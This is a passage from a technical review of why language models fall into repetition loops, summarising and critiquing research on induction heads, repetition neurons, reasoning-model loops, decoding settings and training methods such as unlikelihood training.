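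*Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (Hernandez et al., 2022) found that training on repeated data harmed copying more than prediction in general. The paper measured copying by each model's loss on one paragraph of *Harry Potter* pasted 11 times in a row. When repeated data made up 3% of training and was repeated the most harmful number of times, models copied only as well as models a third of their size trained without repeated data, although their overall loss matched that of models only about 15% smaller. Prefix matching, the attention pattern that defines induction heads, also got disproportionately worse.

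Hernandez and colleagues suggest that memorizing the repeated documents uses up capacity that would otherwise go to general skills. A rough calculation shows how this could still lower the training loss. An 800-million-parameter model has a loss of about 2.0 per token, and a model half that size has about 2.2. If the larger model memorizes a tenth of its training data perfectly and does only as well as the smaller one on the rest, its average loss is 0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98, slightly below 2.0, even though it has become worse at predicting new text.

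In the worst cases, a two-layer model trained on 50% repeated data did no better on later copies of the paragraph than on earlier ones, so self-reinforcement had disappeared. This complicates the data account, because repetition within a passage rewards copying, while repetition of whole documents rewards memorizing. Hernandez and colleagues did not measure loops, so it is unclear whether models with damaged copying also loop less.

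### From copying to looping

In the example above, the induction head made C more likely after A B C A B. If the decoding rule then picks C, the head attends to position 4, which carries the mark "after C", and makes A more likely. After that A, two positions carry the mark "after A", and both contain B. Each further copy of the span adds another match for every token in it.

A simple calculation shows how this could produce self-reinforcement. Suppose that a ten-token span starts to repeat after 100 tokens of other text, and that an induction head gives each matching position 50 times the weight of any other position. These numbers are only for illustration. When the model has written the first token of the next copy, the share of the head's weight on the correct continuation is

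50k / (50k + 101 + 9k)

where k is the number of complete copies so far. The share is 31% after one copy, 63% after five and 78% after twenty, and it can never exceed 85%. It rises quickly and then levels off, as the probabilities that Xu and colleagues measured did.

In *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue that induction heads can dominate the output completely. They asked five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters to repeat a token between 2 and 512 times. Beyond a certain number, the models wrote far more copies than requested, sometimes until they reached the output limit.

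To measure each head's influence, they used a method called activation patching. They ran a model on a sequence with a pattern to copy, then on an altered version with the token to be copied replaced by a random one. Then they ran the altered version again, but with one head's output taken from the original run. The head's importance is

I = (patched score − altered score) / (original score − altered score)

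where each score is the one the model gives to the correct token. A head that fully restores the score has an importance of 1. Wang and colleagues classed the top 2% of heads as induction heads, and called their influence toxic when they accounted for at least 65% of the total importance of all heads.

They argue that toxicity sustains itself, since copying makes the next token more predictable and predictable text makes further copying more likely. The idea is plausible, but their formal version is weak. They claim that under toxicity the entropy of the predictions falls at every step by at least kτ log|V|, where k is a positive constant, τ is the induction heads' share of the importance and |V| is the vocabulary size. Entropy must stay between zero and log|V|, so when τ is at least 0.65, it could fall this fast for at most 1/(0.65k) steps. The bound therefore can't hold throughout an endless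 loop.

The models made too many copies of common words and numbers but often stopped early with rare tokens. An induction head should copy any token, so this difference needs another explanation. The researchers also conclude that the models can count, because the errors were mostly too many copies rather than too few. However, a model that had lost count and kept copying would make the same errors.

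A long run of one word doesn't always lead to a stable loop. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) studies models that start repeating a word as instructed and then drift into unrelated text. It links this drift to attention sinks, the tendency of attention heads to place a very large share of their weight on the first token.

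### Repetition neurons and features

Each layer of a Transformer also contains a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. Its units are called neurons. Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, looked for neurons that become more active when a model starts to loop. They collected 1,000 looping texts from each of four models with 1.8 to 3 billion parameters. For every neuron, they measured how much its average activation changed from the 30 tokens before the repetition began to the 30 tokens after. Only a small number of neurons showed a large increase, and the activation of the strongest ones kept rising as the loop continued.

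A neuron might become active in response to repetition without helping to cause it, so Hiraoka and Inui also changed the activations. In 100 new texts, they set the repetition neurons to zero from the point where each text began to repeat. This reduced the number of texts that looped by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings, and worked better than switching off random neurons. Adding 1 to the activations in texts that hadn't looped increased repetition. One model finished its current sentence and then began to copy sentences from before the intervention, which suggests that the neurons promote copying in general rather than any particular phrase.

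Hiraoka and Inui conclude that these neurons are responsible for roughly 30% of the repetition problem. The experiment doesn't support such a precise figure, because other parts of the model may compensate when the neurons are off, and activating randomly chosen neurons also caused many loops.

The layers with many repetition neurons don't closely match those with many induction heads. In Gemma-2B, both were common in some of the same layers, but induction heads were most common in layer 14 of 18 and repetition neurons in the last layer. In Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.2-3B, the two didn't align strongly. Some groups of repetition neurons in earlier layers instead coincided with heads that attend to previous copies of the current token, rather than to the tokens that followed those copies.

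A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, therefore used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild a layer's activations from a few items in a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) wᵢ

Here x is the list of activations, b is a constant, each wᵢ is a direction called a feature, and fᵢ(x) is that feature's strength. Most features have zero strength at any one time. Researchers can strengthen a feature by adding more of its direction to x.

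To find the relevant layers, they gave models sentences such as "He hit Jack Jack Jack" and measured how much each layer favoured "Jack" over "Jackson". In GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, the middle and final layers contributed most. They then strengthened features in those layers one at a time and labelled each one a repetition feature if the output became repetitive enough. This selection guarantees that strengthening those features causes repetition, at least in the texts used to choose them. Switching the features off reduced repetition, which is better evidence because they had not chosen the features for that effect.

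### Separating loops from useful copying

Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, tested whether researchers can suppress loops without damaging useful copying. They gave Llama-3.1-8B ten example sequences, labelled "Foo" if they followed a pattern, such as XHXH, and "Bar" if they did not, then had it label a new sequence. The table shows the change in the share of patterned sequences that the model labelled correctly across five such tasks.

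| Parts switched off | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 250 repetition neurons in middle layers | −1.5 to −7 |
| 250 repetition neurons in late layers | −38 to −68 |
| The top 3% of heads by prefix matching | −53 to −77 |
| The same heads and late neurons together | more than −90 in three tasks |

Doan and colleagues also applied these interventions to 100 texts that would otherwise have looped. Switching off the late neurons reduced repetition by up to 40% but badly damaged pattern recognition and translation. Switching off the middle neurons also reduced loops, with much less harm. Translation scores fell by at most 0.8 BLEU points, compared with 3.6 to 12 for the late neurons. Some of the mechanisms behind loops therefore seem separable from those that models need for in-context learning.

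Switching off the top 3% of heads also cut repetition sharply, but some of the repetition returned when Doan and colleagues removed more heads. Removing random heads reduced repetition somewhat too. Neither result would be expected if induction heads alone caused the loops.

The paper proposes that induction heads detect a pattern and then activate repetition neurons, which produce the copy. The joint experiment only weakly supports that sequence. If all the information passed from the heads to the neurons, removing both groups would do little more damage than removing the heads alone. The extra damage in the experiment suggests that the two groups work partly in parallel, although the heads left in place may also have kept activating the neurons.

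### Two kinds of loop

A loop can also start when the prompt contains no repeated text. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon compare these loops with loops that the prompt sets up. They gave Pythia-1.4B the first 50 characters of 16,000 sentences, and under greedy decoding 82% of the outputs contained repetition. For each loop, they made a second prompt containing only the repeated span, written twice. Both prompts led to the same output, so any differences inside the model could not come from the words it produced.

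After ordinary text, the model's confidence was high from the first cycle. When the prompt contained only the repeated span, its confidence started low and rose sharply around the second cycle. Part of this difference comes from the experiment's design. Greedy decoding had chosen the span because it was likely after the original sentence, and the second prompt didn't include that sentence.

The attention heads provide stronger evidence. Mahaut and Franzon estimated how much each head favoured the next token of the loop over the likeliest token that would break it. Two heads favoured the loop in both conditions. After ordinary text, their preference for it peaked only at the second cycle, when the context contained enough repetitions to copy. Among the other heads, one strongly favoured the loop after ordinary text but opposed it after the copying prompt, and another favoured it only after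 the copying prompt.

After ordinary text, most heads promoted the loop to some degree and none strongly suppressed it. After the copying prompt, most heads had little effect, a few strongly promoted the loop, and a growing number suppressed it. The researchers suggest that a loop can begin through a tendency spread across many heads, and that copying heads contribute once the context contains a couple of repetitions.

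Nucleus sampling also affected the two kinds of loop differently. When the context contained several cycles, the model usually kept repeating the same words after a copying prompt. After ordinary text, it often still repeated itself but with different words, so breaking one loop doesn't remove the tendency to form another.

These results are good evidence that induction heads don't fully explain the loops, but they don't establish two separate causes. Mahaut and Franzon measured what each head promoted without switching any heads off, so they can't tell which heads the loops depended on. The smallest model they tested, Pythia-70M, relied on the same two heads in both conditions, and they ran the 6.9-billion-parameter model at reduced precision, so the distinction may depend on model size. Even so, the distinction helps explain why removing induction heads or repetition neurons prevents only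 some loops.

### When changing one neuron stops a loop

Some loops respond to very small changes. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) studied Google's Gemma 4 models, which often loop when a user asks for a long list of facts. Asked for the 88 constellations, the smallest model, E2B, listed 47 mostly correct entries and then gave "Volans" for the remaining 41.

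Reversing the sign of one neuron's output in E2B reduced the number of loops from 13 in 128 outputs to zero on the prompts and random seeds used to develop the method. On new prompts and seeds, the same edit reduced them only from 6 to 4 in 96 outputs. It prevented five loops but caused three new ones, so the difference could easily be chance. Fewer outputs also came to a natural end.

Larger edits worked better on the new tests, though not in every model. The 26B model routes each token to a few of its many small feed-forward networks, called experts, so there the researchers disabled experts instead of neurons. As a control, they made five random edits of the same size in the same layers of each model.

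| Model | Parts changed | Loops before, of 96 | Loops after, of 96 | Better than all five random edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 2 neurons | 6 | 1 | Only with reasoning off |
| E4B | 3 neurons | 18 | 2 | Yes |
| 26B | 3 experts | 9 | 6 | No |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons | 13 | 3 | Only with reasoning on |

All the loops in these tests occurred on reworded versions of the development prompts, so the edits may not work on other kinds of task. The edits that improved E2B also lowered the share of correct items it included on lists with a known set of answers, from 80% to 70%.

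Lazaridis and colleagues ranked neurons by how much they appeared to support a loop, but the rankings from different loops on the same prompt were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.06 in E4B. In E2B, the next repeated word depended most on layers 13 to 15, but the most effective edit was in layer 10. When they switched off the three neurons that most favoured the loop, 4 of the 13 loops remained, so other neurons could apparently sustain them.

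An edit that stops repetition may also leave the underlying problem in place. In Qwen3.5-4B, reversing 100 neurons removed repetition from 111 outputs, but 54 of those still ran to the length limit. In the two larger Gemma models, long outputs often stopped repeating word for word but kept correcting the same uncertain fact, and the edit can't supply an answer the model hasn't learned.

One neuron can therefore stop a loop on a particular prompt when its effect happens to be decisive, but the evidence doesn't show that any one neuron controls loops in general.

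### What a mechanism can settle

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that developers choose how a model learns but not what it learns. Research on circuits can show what a model has learned to do, but it can't show by itself whether the result is a mistake. Even a perfect model should expect text that has repeated several times in a row to repeat again, and its induction heads could look just as active as those of a model that has mistakenly learned to overestimate repetition. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to compare each model's probability of repeating with how often people repeat themselves in the same context.

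Interventions can give some indirect evidence about the training objective. Induction heads and late repetition neurons support useful predictions, so likelihood training favours them even if they also sustain loops, but Doan and colleagues could switch off the middle-layer neurons with little harm. Hiraoka and Inui likewise found that switching off repetition neurons did not greatly affect perplexity. If the loss is nearly the same with or without these neurons, likelihood training puts little pressure on a model to remove them. That would fit the view that the objective penalizes loops too lightly. Studying circuits can't show whether it is the wrong objective, because that depends on what people want from the model.

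## Why reasoning models loop on hard problems

To judge whether a model repeats itself too often, researchers need an expected rate of repetition, which is hard to work out for models trained on human text. But many reasoning models were distilled from a larger teacher model, so researchers can run the teacher on the same problems and compare how often the two models loop.

Pipis and colleagues made this comparison in a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They gave nine open reasoning models 60 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school contest, and collected 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures.

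### Which models loop

These are the shares of responses that looped under greedy decoding, by the strict criterion of 30 tokens repeated 20 times:

| Model | Looping responses |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5B | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 7B | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 32B | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama, 8B | 54% |
| OpenThinker3, 1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3, 7B | 10% |
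| QwQ-32B, teacher of both OpenThinker3 models | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |

The smaller OpenThinker3 model was trained on QwQ-32B's reasoning but looped more than seven times as often. Both used greedy decoding, so the decoding rule alone can't explain the gap. If OpenThinker3 had learned QwQ-32B's distribution exactly, the two would have looped equally often. The gap is the most direct evidence that errors in learning cause loops. It doesn't show how large the errors are, because a tiny difference in probability can lead to a completely different text under greedy decoding.

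Within each family, larger models looped less. This was also true of the two families tested on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. The ordinary instruction-tuned versions of several of these models hardly looped, which fits the earlier suggestion that backtracking in the training examples encourages loops.

Most models also looped more on the problems they solved less often. For each exam of 15 problems, the researchers ranked the problems by each model's accuracy at a temperature of 0.8, then compared its greedy responses to the five hardest and the five easiest. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of responses to the hard problems and 13% of responses to the easy ones.

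The two Phi-4 models, by contrast, looped more often on easy problems. They often solved a problem, began to present the answer, and then repeated phrases like "We'll produce answer in plain text" until they ran out of tokens. They got as far as presenting an answer more often when the problem was easy. Difficulty is therefore a common trigger for loops, but not the only one.

Phi-4-reasoning-plus is Phi-4-reasoning with a light round of reinforcement learning, which made almost no difference to looping. This one comparison can't show whether more reinforcement learning would help.

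### When the right step is hard to learn

Pipis and colleagues explain the link with difficulty by considering what a model learns when it can't tell which step comes next. Suppose there are n equally common kinds of problem, each with its own correct next step. In the training traces, the author takes the correct step with probability 1 − p. With probability p, the author takes an easy step that is available in every problem, such as going back to restate the question. Now suppose the model can't distinguish the n kinds of problem. It has to use the same probabilities for all of them, and its average loss is

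ℓ = −p log q₀ − (1 − p) · (1/n) Σ log qᵢ

where q₀ is the probability it gives to the easy step and qᵢ the probability it gives to the correct step for problems of kind i. Their Proposition 3.1 states that the loss is smallest when

q₀ = p and qᵢ = (1 − p)/n

The easy step, going back, keeps its full probability p, while the n indistinguishable steps forward split the remaining 1 − p equally. If p = 0.3 and there are five steps forward, each gets 0.7/5 = 0.14, so greedy decoding goes back. If there are only two, each gets 0.35, so it moves forward, although it may choose the wrong step. Greedy decoding goes back whenever n is greater than (1 − p)/p. At p = 0.3, that takes three indistinguishable steps. If authors went back only 1% of the time, it would take 100 steps.

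If going back returns the model to much the same situation, it will go back again. Pipis and colleagues call this risk aversion, though the model isn't weighing risks. It assigns exactly the right probability to going back, and its only error is about which way to go forward.

In the earlier example, a model placed 1% of its probability on loops with almost no increase in loss. Here, failing to learn the right step adds 0.7 · log 5, or 1.13, to the average loss at every such decision. Learning it would clearly lower the loss, so the problem is in the learning, not the objective. Still, if such decisions came only once in 1,000 tokens, they would add just 0.001 to the average loss per token. The decoding rule matters too, because pure sampling from the same model would go back only 30% of the time, as the training traces do.

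The proposition fits real language less neatly because a step in a proof consists of many tokens, and greedy decoding chooses them one at a time. If all five candidate steps began with the word "Since", that word would have a probability of 0.7, and greedy decoding would choose it rather than go back. The mechanism works best when the possible next steps begin with different words.

### Testing the idea on a graph

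In the path-finding task described earlier, every step is a single token, so this difficulty doesn't arise. The hard step is choosing a spoke at the central point, where Bachmann and Nagarajan's models could only guess. The easy step is jumping back to the start, which the training routes did, as before, with probability 0.3 at each point. With greedy decoding, a perfect learner would go straight to the goal.

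With five spokes of four links each, the model retrained after the padding correction reached the goal 5.48% of the time under greedy decoding. Picking a spoke at random and following it would have succeeded 20% of the time. The model did worse because it often moved back and forth between the start and the centre instead of choosing a spoke. When the spokes were two links long, the model learned to find the right one, and the loops disappeared.

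The loops reappeared in smaller models. On a version of the short-spoke task with more possible labels for the points, the 12-layer model averaged no returns from the centre to the start under greedy decoding, while a two-layer model averaged about 10 and a one-layer model about 53. This matches the survey, in which smaller models looped more.

However, the small models also overestimated the probability of jumping back, which the proposition implies should stay at 0.3. At the central point in greedy routes, the one-layer model gave it an average of 0.745, and the two-layer model gave it 0.472. Long loops contribute many visits to these averages, but when every route counts equally, the figures are still 0.53 and 0.36. Pipis and colleagues suspect that networks overlearn common, simple actions before they learn harder ones, but they haven't tested this thoroughly.

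### Errors that persist

A model can also loop when no step is hard to learn. In another version of the task, each training route started at the centre, followed a randomly chosen spoke to its end, and returned to the centre if the goal wasn't there. Each of the five spokes therefore has a correct probability of 0.2 on every visit to the centre.

The trained model came close, with errors of around 0.05, but the errors changed little between visits. Its top choice was the same on 80% of consecutive visits, so greedy decoding kept returning to a spoke that had already failed. The most visited spoke in each route averaged 11.84 visits, and the model reached the goal only 44% of the time. At every positive temperature tested, it succeeded about 99% of the time.

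The model's preference for a spoke must come partly from something other than its earlier choices making it more likely to choose that spoke again. Its second choice also stayed the same on 60% of consecutive visits, although greedy decoding never selects the second choice. Pipis and colleagues see a similar pattern in OpenThinker3-1.5B's repeated mistake on the divisibility problem.

Greedy decoding could loop in this experiment even if the model had learned perfectly, which weakens the evidence that it learned poorly. Because the training routes did not favor untried spokes, a perfect learner would give all five spokes exactly the same probability, and a program that broke ties by always taking the first option would revisit one spoke forever. At a temperature of 1, the trained model's routes averaged 29.56 tokens, against 29.92 for the training distribution, so it had learned to imitate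 the routes well.

The researchers then changed the training routes to favor unvisited spokes. Once a route had visited a spoke, they lowered that spoke's probability by 0.1 and divided the difference among the unvisited spokes. After one failure, the spoke just visited has a probability of 0.1 and the other four have 0.225 each, so greedy decoding would repeat the failed spoke only if a learning error closed the gap of 0.125. With this change, the trained model never revisited a spoke under greedy decoding and reached the goal every time.

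Hard steps and persistent errors can also combine. In a version with ten spokes, the training routes took the correct spoke half the time and each of four wrong ones with probability 0.125. Suppose the model can't tell the spokes apart until it has tried one. After a failure, it can recognize the failed spoke and correctly give it 0.125. The remaining 0.875 is split evenly among the nine other spokes, so each gets about 0.097. The failed spoke is then the most probable choice, even though it is the only one the model could know is wrong. In the experiment, the most visited spoke received an average of 16.89 visits under greedy decoding, and accuracy was 15%.

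### What a higher temperature leaves unsolved

Raising the temperature reduced looping in every reasoning model that Pipis and colleagues tested. But it doesn't make the model better at identifying the right step, so the model may try different steps without making progress instead of looping.

They measured this on the five-spoke task with training routes that sometimes explored a wrong spoke. At the centre, the routes took the correct spoke with probability 0.5, took a wrong one with probability 0.2, and jumped back with probability 0.3. At a temperature of 1, the trained model's routes averaged 67.4 tokens, 2.74 times the perfect learner's average of 24.6. The model reached the goal within the length limit 72% of the time, while a perfect learner almost always did.

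The even spread of probability among the spokes can account for the extra length. Under the task's rules, a route with the correct probabilities averages about 25 tokens. If each spoke instead has a probability of 0.14, the average rises to about 87 tokens without the length limit, which would lower it by cutting off the longest routes.

A higher temperature also helps only if the model has learned to explore. When the training routes included no exploration, accuracy at positive temperatures stayed near the 20% expected from guessing. Those routes always returned to the same spoke after jumping back, so a model that started on the wrong spoke had learned to keep returning to it.

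Real reasoning models show the same limitation. At high temperatures, the OpenThinker3 students rarely looped but still wrote much longer responses than their teacher. Pipis and colleagues cut off two of the smaller student's greedy responses at critical points and sampled 50 continuations from each model. They used GPT-5 to judge whether each continuation made progress, defined as finding a key insight, correcting the mistake or completing the count, depending on the point.

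| Where they cut the text | Student, T = 0.7 | Student, T = 1 | Teacher, T = 0.7 | Teacher, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter-grouping problem, before the final loop | 1 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 34 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| Divisibility problem, at the first contradiction | 19 of 50 | 21 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| Divisibility problem, as the final loop began | 10 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 34 of 50 | 42 of 50 |

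Even at a higher temperature, the student did far worse than its teacher from the first two points. Raising the temperature helped much more at the third, where the student had already listed the right combinations of digits and only had to move on. Under greedy decoding, the teacher avoided looping from the first two points, but all five of its continuations from the third entered the student's loop. This supports the earlier suggestion that a teacher can prevent a loop more easily than it can end one, although the evidence comes from only two problems.

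### Repetition as a fallback

Models also repeat themselves when they run out of facts. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) treat repetition and invention as two fallbacks for a model that lacks the knowledge to continue. They gave models 95 prompts such as "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings", which has only five correct answers, and classified each item in the model's list as correct, invented or repeated.

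Larger models in the Pythia family listed more correct items and repeated fewer, but they also invented more. This pattern held when the prompt didn't ask for 25 items. From the smaller to the larger models, repeated items fell from 16.4 to 9.7 per list, while invented items rose from 2.9 to 6.2. Models also repeated less and invented more as training went on, and again after instruction training. A model that loops less may therefore be making errors that are harder to notice.

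Raising the temperature similarly made Pythia-12B repeat fewer items but invent more and give fewer correct ones. As in the graph results, randomness reduces repetition without supplying the missing knowledge.

Ivgi and colleagues also found that lists usually began with correct items, followed by invented ones and then repeats. They interpret this as a shift to simpler fallbacks as uncertainty grows. But part of the order follows from how they count repeats. An item counts as repeated only if it has already appeared, so even names drawn from a hat and put back each time would repeat more towards the end. This doesn't explain why correct items came before invented ones.

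The fallback account and the hard-step account are compatible, since in both the model has a safe continuation but no good way to proceed. But Ivgi and colleagues tested only factual recall and used no reasoning models. Their experiments also don't explain why repetition is the simplest fallback. Copying circuits may be part of the reason, because they can continue a pattern without knowledge of the subject.

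### Loops of meaning before loops of text

Meaning begins to repeat before wording does, so Duan and colleagues looked for signs that come just before exact repetition. They compared 50 looping responses with 50 that didn't loop. Shortly before a loop, sentences began with words such as "But" and "Wait" unusually often, and the model's attention concentrated on earlier uses of those words. In a typical passage, the model tried an approach, rejected it and tried much the same approach again.

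Duan and colleagues conclude that this concentration of attention drives the loops. Their comparison doesn't establish that, because whatever makes a stuck model write "Wait" more often may also make it loop later. Still, if the reasoning starts repeating before the wording does, copying exact text can't have started the problem, although it helps explain why the loop never ends.

They also used the early signs to predict loops. A classifier reads the model's internal state after each sentence i and produces a score xᵢ, which is higher when the state resembles those found in loops. The program then keeps a running total:

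Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − r)

where r is the average score in responses that don't loop. One odd sentence has little effect, but a long run of them raises the total, and the program gives a warning when the total stays above a threshold for several sentences. Across eight models, it predicted between 64% and 76% of loops, on average 36 to 51 sentences before exact repetition began. It also gave false warnings for 24% to 34% of normal responses. Half of the test responses looped, which is far more than in ordinary use. If only one response in ten looped, about three-quarters of the warnings for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B would be false.

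Duan and colleagues disagree with Pipis and colleagues about model size. They found no significant correlation between looping and either size or distillation on LoopBench, their set of 700 arithmetic and logic problems designed to provoke loops. Their own figures look different when loops of statements and loops of digits are separated:

| Model | Statement loops | Digit loops |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 7B | 44.9% | 17.1% |
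| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 14B | 37.1% | 19.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 32B | 36.0% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 10.4% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3, 14B | 5.4% | 22.0% |
| Qwen3, 32B | 4.3% | 26.4% |

In both families, statement loops became less common as the models grew, as Pipis and colleagues would expect. Digit loops showed no such trend, and in Qwen3 they became more common. Models without reasoning training had about as many digit loops as the reasoning models but hardly any statement loops, so the two kinds of loop probably have different causes.

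The figures support Duan and colleagues on distillation. A newer distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, had statement loops on 6.3% of the problems, a lower rate than Qwen3-8B. This suggests that distillation can leave a student model with large errors but doesn't always do so.

### Developers' advice and loops in practice

On AIME 2025, no model in Duan and colleagues' main comparison looped in more than 10% of responses. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B looped in 6.7%, compared with 37% in Pipis and colleagues' tests on two years of the exam. The two teams defined loops differently, but the main reason for the gap is probably that Duan and colleagues didn't use greedy decoding in their main comparison.

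Developers also advise users to avoid greedy decoding. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) reports that they usually recommend temperatures from 0.6 to 1 for reasoning models, partly to prevent loops. *Qwen3 8B Instruct*, NVIDIA's copy of the documentation that warns against greedy decoding, gives a temperature of 0.6 for the reasoning mode.

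For general reasoning with Qwen3.5-4B, released in 2026, Qwen recommends a temperature of 1, nucleus sampling with p = 0.95, top-k sampling, and a presence penalty of 1.5. For precise coding, it recommends a temperature of 0.6 and no presence penalty, perhaps because code has to reuse the same names and symbols. In *Inconsistent parameters recommendation*, PhilippeEiffel quotes the documentation for a later model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which recommends a temperature of 1 and a presence penalty of 1.5 for reasoning tasks without thinking mode.

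These settings make loops less likely but can't fully prevent them. Under Chen and Wang's formula, a presence penalty of 1.5 raises the locking threshold only from 0.95 to about 0.988.

The developers' documentation, reproduced in DeepInfra's *Qwen3.5-2B*, warns that this model is more likely than others in its family to enter "thinking loops", even at the recommended settings. It advises users to watch the output as it arrives so they can interrupt a loop. It also allows a presence penalty of up to 2, but notes that high values can make the model mix languages and perform slightly worse.

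*Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) found similar behaviour in Qwen3.5-4B, whose reasoning was very long and heavily repetitive, especially on the two tests where it performed worst. The share of repeated four-token spans exceeded 0.6 on one and 0.4 on the other, and the researchers read the output and confirmed that many responses were loops. Tiny Aya L2-Thinker, trained with the same context length, kept its reasoning short on easier tests and used more tokens on advanced mathematics. Longer texts inevitably reuse more phrases, which explains some of the link between length and repetition, but the extra tokens didn't make Qwen3.5-4B more accurate.

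Commercial models from 2025 looped less on LoopBench. With reasoning turned on, Claude Opus 4.1 looped on 4.7% of the problems and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 5.3%. Almost all of the loops were digit loops, and neither model looped on AIME 2025. These rates are weak evidence of how often the models loop in everyday use, because LoopBench consists of problems that tend to cause loops.

Users' reports of looping are harder to interpret because the software that runs a model can also cause it. In *QwQ-32B*, a guide to running the model of that name, Unsloth notes that people had encountered endless output and heavy repetition, and offers corrected files and instructions for particular programs. Some of those loops may therefore have come from faulty software or settings rather than from what the model learned.

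The agent described in *Qwen/Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (and FP8) has landed* repeated its tool calls. According to the user, it would also finish a large file, reject it and start again with a different approach, sometimes several times. The user had tried several versions of the model and the software, as well as the recommended settings. A temperature of 0.4 with a multiplicative penalty of 1.1 seemed stable at first, but the repetition returned at around 30,000 tokens of context. Each new version of the file might have contained different text, so a penalty on repeated tokens would not necessarily have stopped the agent from starting over.

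## Training models not to repeat

Sampling settings and repetition penalties don't change the model, so users have to apply them every time it generates text. Researchers have also tried to train models not to loop, usually by adding a term to the training loss that penalizes repetition.

### Unlikelihood training

Welleck and colleagues see two flaws in the likelihood loss. It depends on how probable the correct token is, not on whether that token ranks first, even though greedy decoding always picks the top-ranked token. It also scores one token at a time, so it doesn't measure the quality of a whole generated passage.

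Their remedy, unlikelihood training, keeps the usual loss and adds a penalty for a set C of unwanted tokens:

− log q(xₜ | context) − α Σ log(1 − q(c | context))

where the sum runs over the tokens c in C, and α sets the weight of the penalty. C contains every token that has already appeared in the text, except the one the author wrote next. With α = 1, an unwanted token with a probability of 0.01 adds 0.01 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.9 adds 2.30.

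The gradient of the loss determines how each training step changes the scores. Suppose there are three candidate words, one of which is an unwanted repeat. The table shows the direction and relative size of the change in each word's score when α is 1.

| Word | Probability | Likelihood alone | With unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author's word | 0.2 | +0.8 | +1.1 |
| Unwanted repeat | 0.6 | −0.6 | −1.2 |
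| Unrelated word | 0.2 | −0.2 | +0.1 |

The penalty doubles the downward push on the repeated word's score. Because the repeated word has more than half the probability, the penalty also raises the unrelated word's score, which the ordinary loss would lower.

The extra term changes what even a perfect learner would learn. Suppose only one earlier word could plausibly come next, and people write it with probability r. The average loss is then smallest when

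q = r / [r + (1 + α)(1 − r)]

With α = 1, token-level unlikelihood training gives a word that people repeat half the time a probability of one third. Likelihood training would give it the correct value of one half. Token-level unlikelihood therefore reduces the probability of legitimate repetition as well as of loops.

This version still trains only on human-written contexts. Welleck and colleagues therefore added a sequence-level version, in which the model is given 50 tokens of an article and continues it for 100 tokens by greedy decoding. Every token in a repeated span then adds −log(1 − q) to the loss. About half of the 1,500 updates used this penalty, and the rest continued the earlier training on human text. Unlike scheduled sampling, this penalty never trains the model to follow its own text with a word from the original article.

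These are the results on Wikipedia text:

| Training | seq-rep-4, greedy | seq-rep-4, beam search | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.442 | 0.523 | 25.64 |
| Token-level unlikelihood | 0.283 | 0.336 | 26.91 |
| Sequence-level unlikelihood | 0.137 | 0.019 | 25.42 |
| Both | 0.058 | 0.013 | 26.72 |
| Human text | 0.006 | 0.006 | – |

The combined method removed most of the repetition and raised perplexity slightly, but its greedy output still repeated about ten times as much as human text. The sequence-level penalty alone removed more than two-thirds of the repetition and slightly improved perplexity. When Xu and colleagues trained the combined model three times, its repetition score under greedy decoding averaged 0.076, close to the original result. On GPT-2, sequence-level training cut seq-rep-4 from 0.506 to 0.042 with little change in perplexity.

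Crowdworkers preferred the combined model's text to the likelihood model's 82% of the time when both used beam search. When the likelihood model used nucleus sampling instead, they preferred the combined model's text only 59% of the time, which was not a significant difference. A smaller group of language researchers preferred it 83% of the time in the same comparison. The evidence that unlikelihood training beats ordinary sampling is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it improves beam search.

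### Training on artificial loops

Token-level unlikelihood penalizes any wrong prediction of an earlier word, even though an article has to reuse names and set phrases. Xu and colleagues wanted to discourage repeated sentences without discouraging useful copying. Their method, DITTO, takes a random sentence from the training text and repeats it until it fills the context. As before, q(n, l) is the probability of the sentence's l-th token after n copies. The loss for that token is

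− log(1 − | q(n, l) − λ q(n − 1, l) |)

Training treats each token's probability in the previous copy as fixed. With λ = 0.5, the loss is smallest when each token is half as probable as it was in the previous copy, so a token that starts at 0.4 should fall to 0.2, 0.1, and then 0.05. Half of the training uses these artificial loops, and half uses ordinary text, where copying a name still lowers the loss.

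Xu and colleagues compared the methods under greedy decoding. On MAUVE, the measure of resemblance to human text, the highest possible score is 1.

| Training | Repeated four-token spans | Repeated sentences | MAUVE | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
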